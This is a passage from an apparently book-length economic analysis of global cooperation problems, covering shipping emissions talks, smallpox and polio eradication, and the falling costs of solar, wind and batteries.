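Groups that had cooperated better in the dilemma were less likely to abandon it, and staying usually cost them money. Players could blame a disappointing round on bad luck in who they were grouped with. One student recommended the dilemma to future participants but would "wish them a more cooperative group than the one I had". Students in the groups that never left expected about the same contributions in either game, so they saw no reason to settle for a lower maximum.

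Poor results in the dilemma were not enough by themselves to make a group switch to the tipping game. In the third version, groups had to play each game once before they could vote, and the tipping game again paid up to 8. Fifteen of the 20 groups then chose the tipping game in at least one of their two votes. The other five had failed to reach full contribution when required to play it, and they never tried it again. They stayed with the dilemma even though only 8 per cent of their members' choices in its later rounds were contributions.

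Those five groups had played the tipping game without voting for it, which probably hurt them. A majority vote shows that at least three players expect the game to work. A player who voted against it can then expect three others to contribute. That is above the tipping point of 2.5, so the player does better by contributing too. Every group that voted for the tipping game reached full contribution.

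The groups that switched might simply have been better at working together. Barrett and Dannenberg checked this partly by looking at players who had voted for the dilemma and been outvoted. Three-quarters of them earned more in the tipping game than they had before their group switched.

Experiments with students can reveal a mistake that governments might also make, even without lobbying or conflicts of interest. But the students knew the exact payoffs, had identical interests and were bound by a majority vote, whereas governments don't know where the tipping point is and can refuse to sign. Outsiders also got no benefit in the tipping game, while every country benefits from lower emissions. The perfect record of groups that voted for that game is therefore weak evidence of how easily states would do the same.

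Barrett and Dannenberg compare the tanker treaty to the version that paid 8, the ozone treaty to the version that paid 10, and the Kyoto Protocol to the dilemma. The comparison is suggestive, but three treaties interpreted after the fact can't establish it. If it is right, the modest success of the Paris Agreement could make governments slower to try another approach.

### Electric cars, steel and cleaner fuels

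Electric cars have network effects because drivers want chargers and companies want to build chargers where there are drivers. But these effects are mostly national or regional, since chargers in Norway are no use to a driver in Chile. Electric cars have spread in China, Europe and North America even though the three use different plugs. A government can therefore push its own market past a tipping point without a treaty. Other countries benefit mainly from cheaper batteries and carmakers' decisions to stop developing petrol models.

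Steel is less promising. Barrett suggests replacing blast furnaces with a process that uses hydrogen to remove oxygen from iron ore and then melts the iron in an electric furnace. Experience would probably make this cheaper, but a steelmaker gains no compatibility from using the same process as its rivals. As others gave up coal, its price would also tend to fall, which would reward companies that kept their blast furnaces. Steel would therefore remain close to a prisoner's dilemma unless the new process became about as cheap as the old one or importers penalised dirty steel. The same applies to aluminium, where Barrett proposes switching to carbon-free electrodes.

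For aircraft, he suggests synthetic fuel made from hydrogen and carbon dioxide captured from the air. Existing aircraft can burn this fuel in a blend, so airlines can adopt it easily but gain little compatibility when others do.

Barrett's proposed shipping fuel, ammonia made with clean hydrogen, has much stronger network effects. Ships would need new engines and ports new equipment. An owner has little use for an ammonia ship unless ports along its route sell the fuel, and ports have little reason to sell it without customers. Ports could also enforce a standard, as they did with tankers.

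### The shipping emissions framework

Shipping produces about 3 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, and the IMO aims to bring shipping to net zero by or around 2050. In April 2025 it approved a draft Net-Zero Framework, an amendment to MARPOL that combined a fuel standard with a charge on emissions. From 2028 to 2035, ships would have had to reduce their emissions per unit of energy used, with an easier and a harder target for each year. The proposed charge for missing the easier target was $380 per tonne of carbon dioxide, according to Ship & Bunker's *Net-Zero Framework Faces Risk of Being Watered Down* (2026). The money would have gone into a fund to reward clean fuels and help developing countries.

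Governments have still not adopted the net zero shipping framework. In October 2025 they voted to postpone the decision for a year (Mishra, 2025, *Talks on net zero shipping framework shelved*). They met again in London from 30 November to 4 December 2026 but did not vote on adoption. Arsenio Dominguez, the IMO's secretary-general, said that members wanted a compromise and that forcing a decision could make the rules harder to carry out (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*).

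The meeting instead produced a three-page outline for a new text, which Dominguez described as "not agreed text". Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) explains that the outline would begin with one target instead of two and leaves the required cuts undecided. It also includes an option, based on a proposal from a group including Saudi Arabia and Iraq, that would let companies invest in cleaner shipping instead of paying into the fund. If companies could keep the returns, some might profit from missing their targets.

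Talks resume in spring 2027, with formal sessions on 8 April and in October. The rules would take effect in 2029 at the earliest, two years later than planned, and ships would have to comply from 2030.

Compliance with the framework would be harder to check than compliance with a rule requiring separate ballast tanks. An inspector can see whether a ship has an engine that burns ammonia, but the same ship may also be able to burn oil. The inspector also cannot tell by looking at ammonia whether the producer made it with clean electricity or natural gas. Enforcement would depend on fuel records and certificates, and the IMO is still working out which certification schemes to recognise.

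The larger difference from the tanker case is that the United States, which used its importance as a customer in the 1970s to push other countries towards stricter rules, is now using it to push them away from such rules. Carbon Brief reports that most governments, including the EU, China and Brazil, support the framework. Their ports handle far more trade than the rules would need to cover for shipowners to switch. But the United States leads the opposition with Saudi Arabia, and an American official threatened sanctions on ships and cargo from states that supported the framework, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026).

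The five-country example shows how such a threat can work. In the version where outsiders get no benefit, if four countries adopt and the fifth refuses, each of the four gets 8 − 5 = 3. If the fifth can impose a penalty of more than 3 on each adopter, all four do better by not adopting, even though they would be well past the tipping point without the penalty.

Some large flag states, where many of the world's ships are registered, also oppose the framework. Their position matters because an amendment to this part of MARPOL fails if members with half of the world's merchant tonnage object, even after a two-thirds majority has adopted it.

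Large ports could act without the IMO. Since 2024 the EU has charged ships for some of the carbon they emit on voyages to and from its ports. The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, wants a single global rule to replace such charges, so that owners know which fuels to invest in and do not pay twice for the same emissions. Biofuels made up only 1.2 per cent of ships' reported fuel use in 2025, according to Gao. Many owners are ordering dual-fuel ships, which can burn oil now and a cleaner fuel later. These ships will make switching cheaper if the rules take effect, but otherwise their owners can keep burning oil.

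## Smallpox eradication and the limits of a vaccine

A tanker standard can succeed even if a few ports ignore it, but smallpox eradication required every country to stop the virus, because any country where it still spread could reinfect the rest. Edward Jenner demonstrated a vaccine in 1796 and soon predicted that it would wipe out the disease, but smallpox persisted for about 180 more years, until the last natural case in October 1977.

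### What the vaccine changed

Vaccination protects the person who receives it, so people and governments had good reason to use it whatever others did. By the 1960s, rich countries had stopped smallpox from spreading at home, but they kept vaccinating because a traveller could bring the virus back. Guarding against this cost the United States about $150 million in 1968. Vaccinations accounted for $93 million, lost work for $42 million, and checks on ships and other international traffic for most of the rest. A few Americans also died each year from the vaccine.

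This spending could not safely stop until every other country had eliminated the disease too. Eradication was therefore a weakest-link good. Suppose that, in the five-country example, eliminating the disease at home costs each country 5, and each gets 10 if all five succeed and nothing otherwise. Each country gains a net 5 if all succeed, as it did under full contribution before. But if the other four have succeeded, the fifth now gets 5 by eliminating the disease and 0 by not doing so, whereas in the original game it could get 8 by free riding. The dilemma has become a coordination game, although the cost and the total benefit are the same.

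Suppose eliminating smallpox costs each of five countries 5, and each gains 10 if all of them succeed. A country that eliminates the disease while another fails loses 5, so it should try only if it sees at least an even chance that all the others will succeed. If their chances are independent and equal, each of the other four must be about 84 per cent likely to succeed. Smallpox was endemic in 31 countries in 1967, and with 30 others the figure rises to about 98 per cent. In practice, countries faced better prospects because they also gained from eliminating smallpox at home. If that local gain is worth 4 of the 10, a one-in-six chance that all the others will succeed is enough.

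### The last country's choice

*Eradication versus control* (Barrett, 2004) considers what the last country with the disease would do. Eradication costs money once and saves money every year afterwards. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, saving $1 million a year for ever is worth about $33 million today, so a country expecting that saving would spend up to $33 million to finish. If finishing cost $50 million, it would not finish, even if a hundred other countries would each save $1 million a year too. But any one of those countries would gain by paying the missing $17 million by itself. In the original five-country game, by contrast, a country gets only 2 from another's contribution and would have to pay more than 3 to obtain it.

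Barrett's formal model in *Global Disease Eradication* shows that even if all countries are identical, the last one may refuse to take part, because it counts only its own savings and faces less risk from the disease once its neighbours stop exporting infections.

Smallpox doesn't seem to have posed this problem. Barrett reports that India gained about as much from eradication as the United States did, mainly because fewer people fell ill, and the campaign cost India only about $17 million a year. India had tried to eliminate smallpox alone but failed because it lacked the organisation. It needed help more than persuasion, and rich countries had a selfish reason to provide it. The United States saved $150 million a year, which was worth about $5 billion to it, or about 50 times what all international donors spent on the programme.

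This argument depends on countries being able to stop vaccinating. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* (Klepac, Megiddo and colleagues, 2016) models countries that have to vaccinate for ever. In its example with identical countries, the only stable coalition had three members, as in the simple climate treaty model. Larger coalitions protected outsiders so well that members did better by leaving.

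### Who paid for the campaign

The Soviet Union proposed worldwide eradication in 1958, and the World Health Organization's (WHO) governing assembly approved it the next year but provided little money. D. A. Henderson, the American doctor who later led the campaign, recalled little progress over the following seven years. But some 30 countries did stop transmission in those early years, and Bhattacharya and Campani (2020), in *Re-assessing the Foundations*, dispute the common view that the campaign gathered strength only from the mid-1960s.

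Not every country joined at the same time, however. A WHO conference in 1960 urged countries to synchronise their campaigns so that they would not keep reinfecting one another, but Brazil and many African countries declined to start, according to *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, an article on what malaria programmes can learn from smallpox. A call to act at the same time should help in a coordination game, but it could not supply money or trained staff. Dedicated funding from 1967 did more to persuade countries, even though the sums were small.

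The assembly approved that funding in 1966 as part of a ten-year plan budgeted at $2.4 million a year. The plan needed 58 votes and got 60, as Henderson and Klepac (2013) recount in *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox*. Many governments doubted that eradication was possible, and a far more expensive campaign against malaria was already failing.

The United States opposed the plan at first. Much of its support grew out of a scheme to vaccinate West African children against measles. Henderson thought the scheme was a bad idea because the measles vaccine cost $1.75 a dose and the countries could not afford to continue when American money ran out. He and his colleagues proposed adding smallpox vaccine, which cost 1 or 2 cents, and extending the programme to 18 countries. To their surprise, President Johnson approved the full $35 million over five years. This history suggests that the United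 States did not support eradication because it had calculated that it would save $5 billion.

Between 1967 and 1979, international donors provided $98 million to eradicate smallpox, and the countries where it was endemic spent $200 million, according to the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank. The Soviet Union produced more than 1.5 billion doses of vaccine for use in 45 countries over 20 years (Ohiri, Aniebo and Akinlade, *Rethinking malaria*, 2022).

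Barrett estimates that smallpox eradication saves the world about $1.35 billion a year. With future years discounted at 3 per cent, the total saving is 450 times the international spending. The ratio falls to about 150 when spending by the endemic countries is included, and Barrett put it at 90 in an earlier paper. Few public investments have a ratio close to even the lowest of these.

The campaign nevertheless struggled for money throughout. In its first seven years, all donors together gave less than $200,000 a year in cash. Barrett (2007) finds this hard to reconcile with theory, which suggests that neither eliminating the disease nor helping others to do so should have been vulnerable to free riding. He offers two likely explanations. First, the United States would have gained by paying the whole bill but would have gained more if others paid, and it may also have thought sharing was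 fair. Second, the benefits were spread so widely within each country that nobody lobbied hard for them. Sweden and others eventually filled the funding gap.

Some free riding therefore remained, even though the sum needed was tiny compared with the gain. This may conflict with the theory less than Barrett suggests, because the theory implies that somebody will pay in equilibrium, but not who will pay or how long the parties will wait for someone else to do so.

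### A vaccine for hot countries

Much of the delay after Jenner was technical. Smallpox vaccine spoiled in the heat until the 1950s, when Leslie Collier, a British scientist, developed a practical way to freeze-dry it so that it could survive for more than a month at 37°C. But few vaccine laboratories used this method, and Henderson and Klepac report that in 1967 perhaps 80 per cent or more of the vaccine meant for the programme was seriously substandard. Independent testing, a production manual and better equipment solved the problem by 1973.

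A forked needle introduced in the 1960s required only a quarter of the usual vaccine dose. A vaccinator could learn to use it in 15 minutes and then vaccinate about 500 people a day. In Kenya, Uganda, Tanzania and Malawi, good vaccine was enough to eliminate smallpox before the campaign had set up a system for tracing outbreaks.

Other countries needed that system, known as surveillance and containment. Health centres reported cases every week, and a team went to each outbreak, vaccinated the people around it and looked for further cases. Vaccinating each patient's contacts, known as ring vaccination, can stop an outbreak without high coverage across the whole country.

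In India, reports of smallpox passed through so many offices that they often arrived too late. The campaign therefore sent 130,000 health workers to look for cases, aiming to reach 90 per cent of houses every two months. They found the country's last case little more than 18 months after the first search. In Indonesia, workers showed schoolchildren a picture of the rash and asked where they had seen it, since children aged 8 to 12 usually knew about every case nearby.

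By 1973 smallpox was endemic in only five countries. The remaining obstacles included a civil war in Ethiopia and officials in Somalia who would not report cases until there was an epidemic. The last natural case occurred in the Somali town of Merka, and WHO's assembly declared smallpox eradicated in 1980.

### The vaccination game among individuals

A second free rider problem arises within each country. As more people get vaccinated, the unvaccinated become safer and have less reason to accept even a small risk from the vaccine. Suppose that a disease dies out once 80 per cent of people are immune, and that an unvaccinated person's risk of infection falls steadily from 40 per cent when nobody is vaccinated to zero when 80 per cent are. If getting vaccinated is one-hundredth as bad as catching the disease, people will do so only while their risk of infection is above 1 per cent. Coverage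 therefore stops at 78 per cent and the disease survives. Coverage high enough to eradicate the disease is not a Nash equilibrium unless getting vaccinated has no downside.

This reasoning assumes that everyone is equally likely to infect everyone else. *Social Contact Networks and Disease Eradicability under Voluntary Vaccination* (Perisic and Bauch, 2009) instead simulated 5,000 people who each had about ten contacts and could catch a disease only from them. An infected contact had a 2 per cent chance of passing it on each day, the disease killed 30 per cent of those infected, and people believed that the vaccine killed one in a thousand. Someone with one infected contact therefore had a 0.6 per cent chance each day of catching a fatal infection, six times the perceived risk from the vaccine, and chose to be vaccinated. In effect, people formed the rings themselves, and the outbreak soon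 ended.

If each person had 100 contacts and each infected contact was a tenth as dangerous, the daily risk from one of them would be only 0.06 per cent, and a self-interested person would wait. In the simulations, the disease also broke through the rings once people had enough contacts, and a large epidemic followed. Smallpox usually spread through prolonged face-to-face contact, so it was closer to the case with fewer, more dangerous contacts, while measles, which can linger in the air, is closer to the case with 100.

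The simulation shows that voluntary vaccination could have ended smallpox outbreaks, but not how much it contributed in practice. Some Indian states made vaccination compulsory, and elsewhere teams brought the vaccine to people's doors. The campaign also only had to stop transmission everywhere once. People's reluctance to keep getting vaccinated against a vanished disease would undermine permanent control, but it no longer mattered after 1977.

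### Polio and its last two countries

Polio also has effective vaccines and a worldwide eradication programme. Governments launched it in 1988, when the disease was paralysing about a thousand children a day, and aimed to eradicate polio by 2000. Cases have since fallen by more than 99 per cent, but the wild virus is still endemic in Afghanistan and Pakistan.

Afghanistan had 42 polio cases in 2026 by 23 October, compared with 21 in all of 2025, according to Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026). Two weeks later, Herriman's *Polio* (2026) put the total at 50. Pakistan had reported 11 cases by the end of November, nine of them in the north-western province of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, according to Xinhua's *Pakistan reports 11th polio case of 2026* (2026).

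The two countries keep reinfecting each other. Afghan health authorities blame the rise on refugees returning from Pakistan, while Herriman reports that the viruses in three cases in Pakistan's Khyber district were genetically linked to Afghanistan. The countries have planned simultaneous vaccination campaigns for 12 to 18 December. Pakistan alone aims to reach more than 45 million children, or about four million for every case it has found this year. A country that does this is hardly free riding, but in a weakest-link problem, a country that tries hard and falls short affects everyone else in much the same way as one that doesn't try.

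Eradication depends on every place taking part, and sometimes one refuses. In 2004 leaders in the Nigerian state of Kano rejected the polio vaccine, claiming that it contained the AIDS virus and drugs that caused sterility. Polio then spread to several countries that had been free of it.

Polio is also harder to find and stop than smallpox, Henderson and Klepac explain. Most infected people have no symptoms, so teams cannot vaccinate in a ring around each case, and the virus once circulated undetected in Sudan for up to five years. The oral vaccine spoils in heat, and children need several doses. Many developing countries also had more urgent diseases when the programme began, so the countries with the hardest task had relatively little to gain from finishing it.

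The oral polio vaccine contains live virus, which occasionally becomes dangerous again and causes outbreaks. Countries may therefore have to keep vaccinating after the wild virus is gone, perhaps with an injected vaccine that costs at least 20 times as much per dose. In 2004 Barrett cited estimates that ending polio vaccination would save the world $1.5 billion a year, including $230 million for the United States. The case for paying to finish eradication is weaker if countries can't stop vaccinating and collect those savings. Even with the savings in prospect, and with help from Rotary International and private foundations, the eradication programme was $130 million short for 2004 and 2005.

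Barrett and Hoel (2007), in *Optimal Disease Eradication*, find that if eradication is feasible, the best policy is either a low vaccination rate or eradication, never a permanently high rate. Polio vaccination has stayed at a high rate for decades, and the expense makes sense only if it eventually ends.

### What emissions cuts lack

A single country that still harboured smallpox could prevent its eradication, whereas emissions cuts in Europe reduce warming even if Russia makes none. That is partly an advantage, but it also lets countries free ride on others' cuts. No country could enjoy a world without smallpox while still harbouring the disease.

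Eradication also let every country stop paying for vaccination. A country that has eliminated its emissions has to keep them at zero, and if clean energy still costs more than fossil fuels, it has an incentive each year to return to them. In this respect, climate policy is more like the model in which countries have to vaccinate forever and only three of them cooperate.

Climate mitigation also costs far more than smallpox eradication did. International donors spent less than $100 million on smallpox over more than a decade, so one rich country could have paid for everyone and still gained far more than it spent. No country could expect to gain by paying for the whole world's switch to clean energy.

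Nobody made a living from smallpox, and Barrett observes that no political constituency would have opposed its eradication. The campaign still nearly failed for lack of money and staff. A clean technology as cheap as the smallpox vaccine would have to reach many of the same poor countries, and fossil fuel owners would oppose it.

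## Cheap solar power, wind power and batteries

Solar panels, wind turbines and batteries have all become far cheaper since 2010, so part of the breakthrough Rosenberg hopes for may already have arrived, though through several technologies rather than a single invention like Jenner's smallpox vaccine. In some markets people now buy clean technology simply because it costs less, and a treaty would be unnecessary if that were true everywhere. But in other markets it still costs more, and world emissions have barely begun to fall, if at all.

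### How far costs have fallen

*Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026) compares projects worldwide for the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), an intergovernmental body. The table gives its global averages in 2025 dollars. The cost of electricity here is the lifetime cost of building, financing and running a plant, divided by the electricity it produces.

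| | 2010 | 2025 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building a solar farm, per kilowatt | $5,399 | $667 | 88% |
| Solar electricity, per megawatt-hour | $408 | $44 | 89% |
| Building an onshore wind farm, per kilowatt | $2,381 | $976 | 59% |
| Onshore wind electricity, per megawatt-hour | $114 | $33 | 71% |
| Large four-hour battery, per kilowatt-hour | about $2,800 | $140 | 95% |

The cost of wind electricity fell more than the cost of wind farms because newer turbines have longer blades and taller towers, so they produce more electricity per kilowatt of capacity. Including China lowers all these averages. Without it, the 2025 figures would be $55 for solar electricity and $51 for onshore wind.

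The decline in costs has slowed. Solar electricity cost the same in 2025 as in 2024, because higher financing costs and slightly lower output cancelled out the savings on equipment. Battery prices rose in 2026. Kothari's *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time* cites a survey by the research firm BloombergNEF, which found that the average battery pack cost $117 per kilowatt-hour, 5 per cent more than the year before. Demand for grid batteries had risen sharply, and American tariffs made imports more expensive. A year earlier, BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) had forecast another fall. Packs in 2025 were 93 per cent cheaper than in 2010, according to pv magazine (2025), so the rise undoes very little of the long decline.

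### Learning curves

Many manufactured goods become cheaper by a fairly constant percentage each time the total quantity ever produced doubles. Theodore Wright, an aircraft engineer, described this pattern in 1936. The percentage is called the learning rate. If a product has a learning rate L and its cumulative production has doubled n times, its cost is

cost = starting cost × (1 − L)ⁿ.

Dardour and colleagues estimate a learning rate of about 25 per cent for building onshore wind farms. Global onshore wind capacity was 6.7 times as large in 2025 as in 2010, which is 2.74 doublings. The formula predicts a cost of $2,381 × 0.75^2.74, or about $1,080 per kilowatt. The actual cost was $976, so the curve fits reasonably well.

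The formula also explains why costs fall more slowly as an industry grows. In 2010 the world could double its onshore wind capacity by adding about 180 gigawatts. Doubling current capacity will require another 1,200 gigawatts, which would take eight years at the 2025 rate of installation.

A learning curve doesn't prove that building more lowers costs. Falling costs also lead people to build more, and research may lower costs however much anyone builds. Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model*, argued that statistical estimates can't separate these effects properly and tend to exaggerate learning. Regional estimates also give some reason for caution. Dardour and colleagues put the learning rate for solar farms at 49 per cent in Europe and 22 per cent in China. Europe's costs probably fell largely because factories in China, which supplied the whole world, got better at making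 panels, rather than because Europeans learned twice as fast.

Prices can also fall without learning. The price of solar panels dropped by about two-thirds between 2022 and 2024, mainly because Chinese companies had built too many factories, and some sold panels for less than they cost to make. Many battery makers have switched to lithium iron phosphate, which contains no cobalt. According to the International Energy Agency (IEA), these packs were more than 40 per cent cheaper in 2025 than those based on nickel, manganese and cobalt.

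### Who paid for the expensive years

Bell Laboratories in the United States demonstrated a practical silicon solar cell in 1954. The first important customers were builders of satellites, who had few other ways to power them. Japan began subsidising rooftop panels in 1994. Germany then created a much larger market with a law passed in 2000, which guaranteed the owners of new solar panels about €510 per megawatt-hour for 20 years, more than ten times what solar electricity costs on average today. German consumers paid for this through a surcharge on their bills, which came to around €10 billion a year for solar power by the mid-2010s.

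Chinese solar manufacturers expanded to serve Germany and other European markets, with cheap credit from state banks and land from local governments. China introduced a national guaranteed price for solar power in 2011 and soon became the largest market. Denmark played a similar role in wind power by supporting small turbine makers from the late 1970s. Lithium-ion batteries needed less help at first because people would pay a lot for a light camcorder, phone or laptop. Subsidies for electric cars, above all in China, came later.

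So no country paid for the whole of any of these technologies. Early spending that looks wasteful can lower the remaining cost of an invention until a single country would gain by paying it. In the earlier five-country example, an invention that lowered c from 5 to 1 was worth 9 to each country, so none would pay 20 for it alone. But if the work can be done in stages, and some countries have already spent 12 on it for their own reasons, only 8 remains to be paid, which is less than the invention is worth to any one country.

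German politicians had several such reasons. The Greens were in the governing coalition, the country had decided to close its nuclear plants, and ministers hoped for a new export industry. The industry mostly went elsewhere, and Q-Cells, once the world's largest maker of solar cells, became insolvent in 2012. Germany produces only about 2 per cent of the world's emissions, so most of the climate benefit has also gone to other countries. India can now build a solar farm for $545 per kilowatt without having paid for solar power when it was expensive. This is free riding on a large scale, but the investment is so valuable because other countries can use the technology it made cheaper.

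Solar power has no single owner like the one Rosenberg had in mind. Its cost fell because many governments, companies and customers each paid for part of the work, often with little thought of the climate.

### Where clean energy is already the cheaper choice

For most countries, c falls below b only when the clean option costs its buyer about the same as the dirty one or less. Whether it does varies greatly by sector.

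| Sector | Clean alternative | Is it cheaper for the buyer? |
|---|---|---|
| New power plants | Solar, wind and batteries | Usually |
| Existing coal and gas plants | New wind or solar with batteries | In some countries |
| Cars | Battery electric cars | In China, but often not in Europe or North America |
| Steel from iron ore | Clean hydrogen | Rarely |
| Cement | Carbon capture or new ingredients | Rarely |
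| Aviation | Synthetic fuel or biofuel | No |
| Farming | Changes to feed, fertiliser and rice growing | Sometimes, for small cuts |

The change has gone furthest in power generation, the largest source of carbon dioxide. Dardour and colleagues found that 96 per cent of new onshore wind projects and 91 per cent of new large solar projects in 2025 produced electricity for less than the cheapest new fossil fuel plant in the same market. The world added a record of more than 690 gigawatts of renewable capacity that year.

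These comparisons make solar look somewhat better than it is, because a solar farm produces nothing at night. Dardour and colleagues also cite a study of solar farms with enough panels and batteries to deliver steady power 95 per cent of the time. At good sites, this cost between $54 and $82 per megawatt-hour in 2025. The other 5 per cent is about 18 days a year, so most grids would still need some backup. New gas plants cost up to about $100 per megawatt-hour to build and run in Germany, Italy and Japan, but around $53 in the United States, where gas is cheap. Steady solar power is clearly cheaper than gas in the first three countries, and at best costs about the same in the United States.

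An existing coal plant is harder to displace, since its owner pays only for fuel and upkeep. But Dardour and colleagues cite estimates that new wind farms with batteries now cost less than running existing coal and gas plants in several large economies, including China, Germany and the United Kingdom.

Battery prices account for much of the regional difference in how electric cars compare with petrol cars on price. A 60 kilowatt-hour pack costs about $5,300 in China and $8,700 in North America at the average 2026 prices Kothari reports. BloombergNEF found in 2025 that electric cars in China already cost no more than petrol cars in almost every class, while those in Europe and North America were still more expensive.

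Cheap electricity helps less with emissions from cement, steel, aviation and farming. About 60 per cent of the carbon dioxide from cement comes from limestone, which releases the gas when heated, so a cement works would still pollute if its energy were free. Batteries are too heavy for long flights. Cattle and rice fields produce methane, and fertiliser produces nitrous oxide, whatever the price of power. Very cheap electricity would lower the cost of hydrogen, and therefore of clean steel and synthetic jet fuel. But clean options in these sectors still cost more than polluting ones, so the prisoner's dilemma remains.

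### Emissions in 2026

Emissions from fossil fuels will fall by 0.4 per cent in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, according to a projection in the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026*. The international group of scientists published it on 10 November. Solar power, wind power and electric vehicles met two-thirds of the growth in world energy demand. Oil emissions fell by 1.9 per cent, probably because of the Iran conflict rather than any lasting change. Coal emissions rose by 0.6 per cent.

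The projected fall may not be real. Enerdata's *Global Carbon Budget projects 0.4% decline in global fossil CO2 emissions* (2026) gives an uncertainty range from a 1.5 per cent fall to a 0.6 per cent rise. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil fuel CO2 emissions hit record high in 2025* (2025) put that year's emissions at 38.1 billion tonnes, but the estimate is now 38.4 billion, a revision larger than the projected fall.

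Solar panels don't reduce emissions from some sources, such as peat fires. Emissions from peat fires, deforestation and other changes in land use rose in 2026, so total carbon dioxide emissions are set to increase from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes.

The Global Carbon Project expects fossil emissions to fall by 0.9 per cent in China, 1.3 per cent in the United States and 1.5 per cent in the European Union, but to rise by 4.4 per cent in India. China produces 32 per cent of the world's fossil emissions and accounts for half of the emissions that renewable energy and electric vehicles prevent.

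If clean sources meet two-thirds of the growth in demand, they have to grow one and a half times as fast to meet all of it, assuming that demand keeps growing at the same pace and nothing else fills the gap. They would start to cut fossil fuel use only if they grew faster than that. This is within reach, and Corinne Le Quéré, who led a related analysis, thinks a further acceleration could make global emissions start to fall within a few years. Cutting emissions to zero would be much harder.

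### How fossil fuel owners can respond

Rosenberg objects that fossil fuel owners can respond to a moderately cheap clean source by lowering their prices. An efficient gas plant burns about 6.5 million British thermal units of gas to produce a megawatt-hour, so if gas became $5 cheaper per million units, the plant's electricity would become about $33 cheaper per megawatt-hour. In Germany, that would bring power from a new gas plant down from nearly $100 to about $67 per megawatt-hour. Before counting batteries, solar would still be slightly cheaper at $65, and onshore wind clearly cheaper at $52.

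Price cuts are therefore more useful for keeping existing plants and vehicles running than for winning new customers. The cost of producing and delivering the fuel also limits how far sellers can cut. Coal is heavy and its price is often not far above that cost, so its sellers have little room. Some producers in the Persian Gulf can extract oil for around $10 a barrel and have a lot of room, so Rosenberg's argument is strongest for oil. Importing countries can respond by raising fuel taxes as prices fall, so that drivers pay the same and the treasury keeps the difference, but a country that free rides would rather have the cheap fuel.

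In *Public Policies against Global Warming* (2008), the economist Hans-Werner Sinn described how the expectation of a breakthrough in clean energy could raise emissions before the breakthrough comes, which he called the green paradox. Suppose an owner can make a profit of $40 on a barrel of oil today. Invested at 5 per cent a year, the $40 would grow to $65 in ten years, so the owner leaves the oil in the ground only if it is likely to bring a profit of more than $65 by then. If cheap clean energy seems likely to reduce that future profit to $20, the owner sells the oil now.

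*Too Much Oil* (Gerlagh, 2011) distinguishes a weak green paradox, in which emissions rise at first, from a strong one, in which total climate damage over time gets worse. Oil generally gets more expensive to extract as it is used up. When Gerlagh's model includes this, a cheaper clean substitute leaves more oil in the ground permanently, and only the weak paradox occurs.

The real effect may be small. *Should We Be Worried about the Green Paradox?* (Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf, 2014) examines American coal between 1990, when Congress passed limits on sulphur emissions, and 1995, when the limits took effect. Coal prices fell over those years, as Sinn's theory predicts, but there was only weak evidence that power plants burned more coal. Mines and oilfields also take years to expand, and few investors want to pay for new ones they expect to become worthless.

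### Whether clean energy replaces fossil fuels or adds to them

People use more energy when it becomes cheaper, which economists call the rebound effect. This does no direct harm to the climate if the extra energy is clean. A family that runs an air conditioner from its own solar panels is more comfortable and emits nothing. But new uses can absorb clean power that would otherwise have replaced coal, and weaker demand for fossil fuels in one country makes them cheaper in others.

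York (2012), in *Do Alternative Energy Sources Displace Fossil Fuels?*, found that in most countries over the previous fifty years, each unit of electricity from non-fossil sources had displaced less than a tenth of a unit from fossil fuels. That ratio probably no longer holds; if it did, cheap solar power would do almost nothing for the climate. Most of the non-fossil electricity in York's data came from dams and nuclear plants, which governments often built to meet growing demand and which rarely undercut coal on price.

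Dardour and colleagues estimate that renewable power avoided 8.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, but they assume, too generously, that without it every country would have used just as much electricity and made it from coal and gas. If each unit of renewable power displaced only half a unit of fossil power, the figure would be 4.2 billion tonnes. The actual displacement is presumably somewhere between York's estimate of a tenth of a unit and IRENA's assumption of a whole unit, and it should rise as clean power starts to undercut existing plants on price.

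### Grids, finance and incumbents

A solar farm has no fuel to buy, so nearly all its costs come at the start and the price of its power depends heavily on the interest rate. An average farm that costs $667 per kilowatt, lasts 25 years and produces 1,445 kilowatt-hours a year for each kilowatt has to recover about $27 per megawatt-hour to pay for construction if its owners need a return of 3 per cent, and about $51 if they need 10 per cent. Dardour and colleagues report that financing costs range from around 3 per cent in the United States and Australia to more than 10 per cent in the riskiest economies. Countries where energy demand will grow most therefore often face the highest price for clean power. Cheap loans or guarantees from richer countries could lower that price as much as a large improvement in the technology.

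Developers may have to wait years for a permit or a grid connection, which is partly why solar power costs nearly twice as much in Germany and the United States as in China. Vehicles and power plants also slow the transition because they last a long time. If cars last 15 years, about half of those on the road would still burn petrol in seven years even if every new car from now on were electric.

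Governments sometimes deliberately raise the cost of clean energy. In 2025, building a solar farm cost $1,180 per kilowatt in the United States, more than twice as much as in India. American costs rose by 9 per cent that year, partly because of tariffs. Congress also moved up the end date of tax credits for wind and solar power. These choices fit better with Aklin and Mildenberger's account of domestic conflict, since they had little to do with free riding on other countries' emissions cuts.

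### The example of shale gas

Between 2008 and 2012, the price of natural gas in the United States fell by about two-thirds, as companies learned to extract it from shale by drilling horizontally and fracturing the rock. Power companies switched from coal to gas to save money, without any treaty requiring them to. Coal's share of American electricity fell from about half to less than a fifth over the next fifteen years, and emissions from power plants fell with it.

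A gas plant still emits about half as much carbon dioxide as a coal plant for the same electricity, and gas wells and pipelines leak methane. The switch from coal to gas is also reversible. American coal emissions jumped in 2025, when gas became more expensive, and the Global Carbon Project expects them to fall again in 2026.

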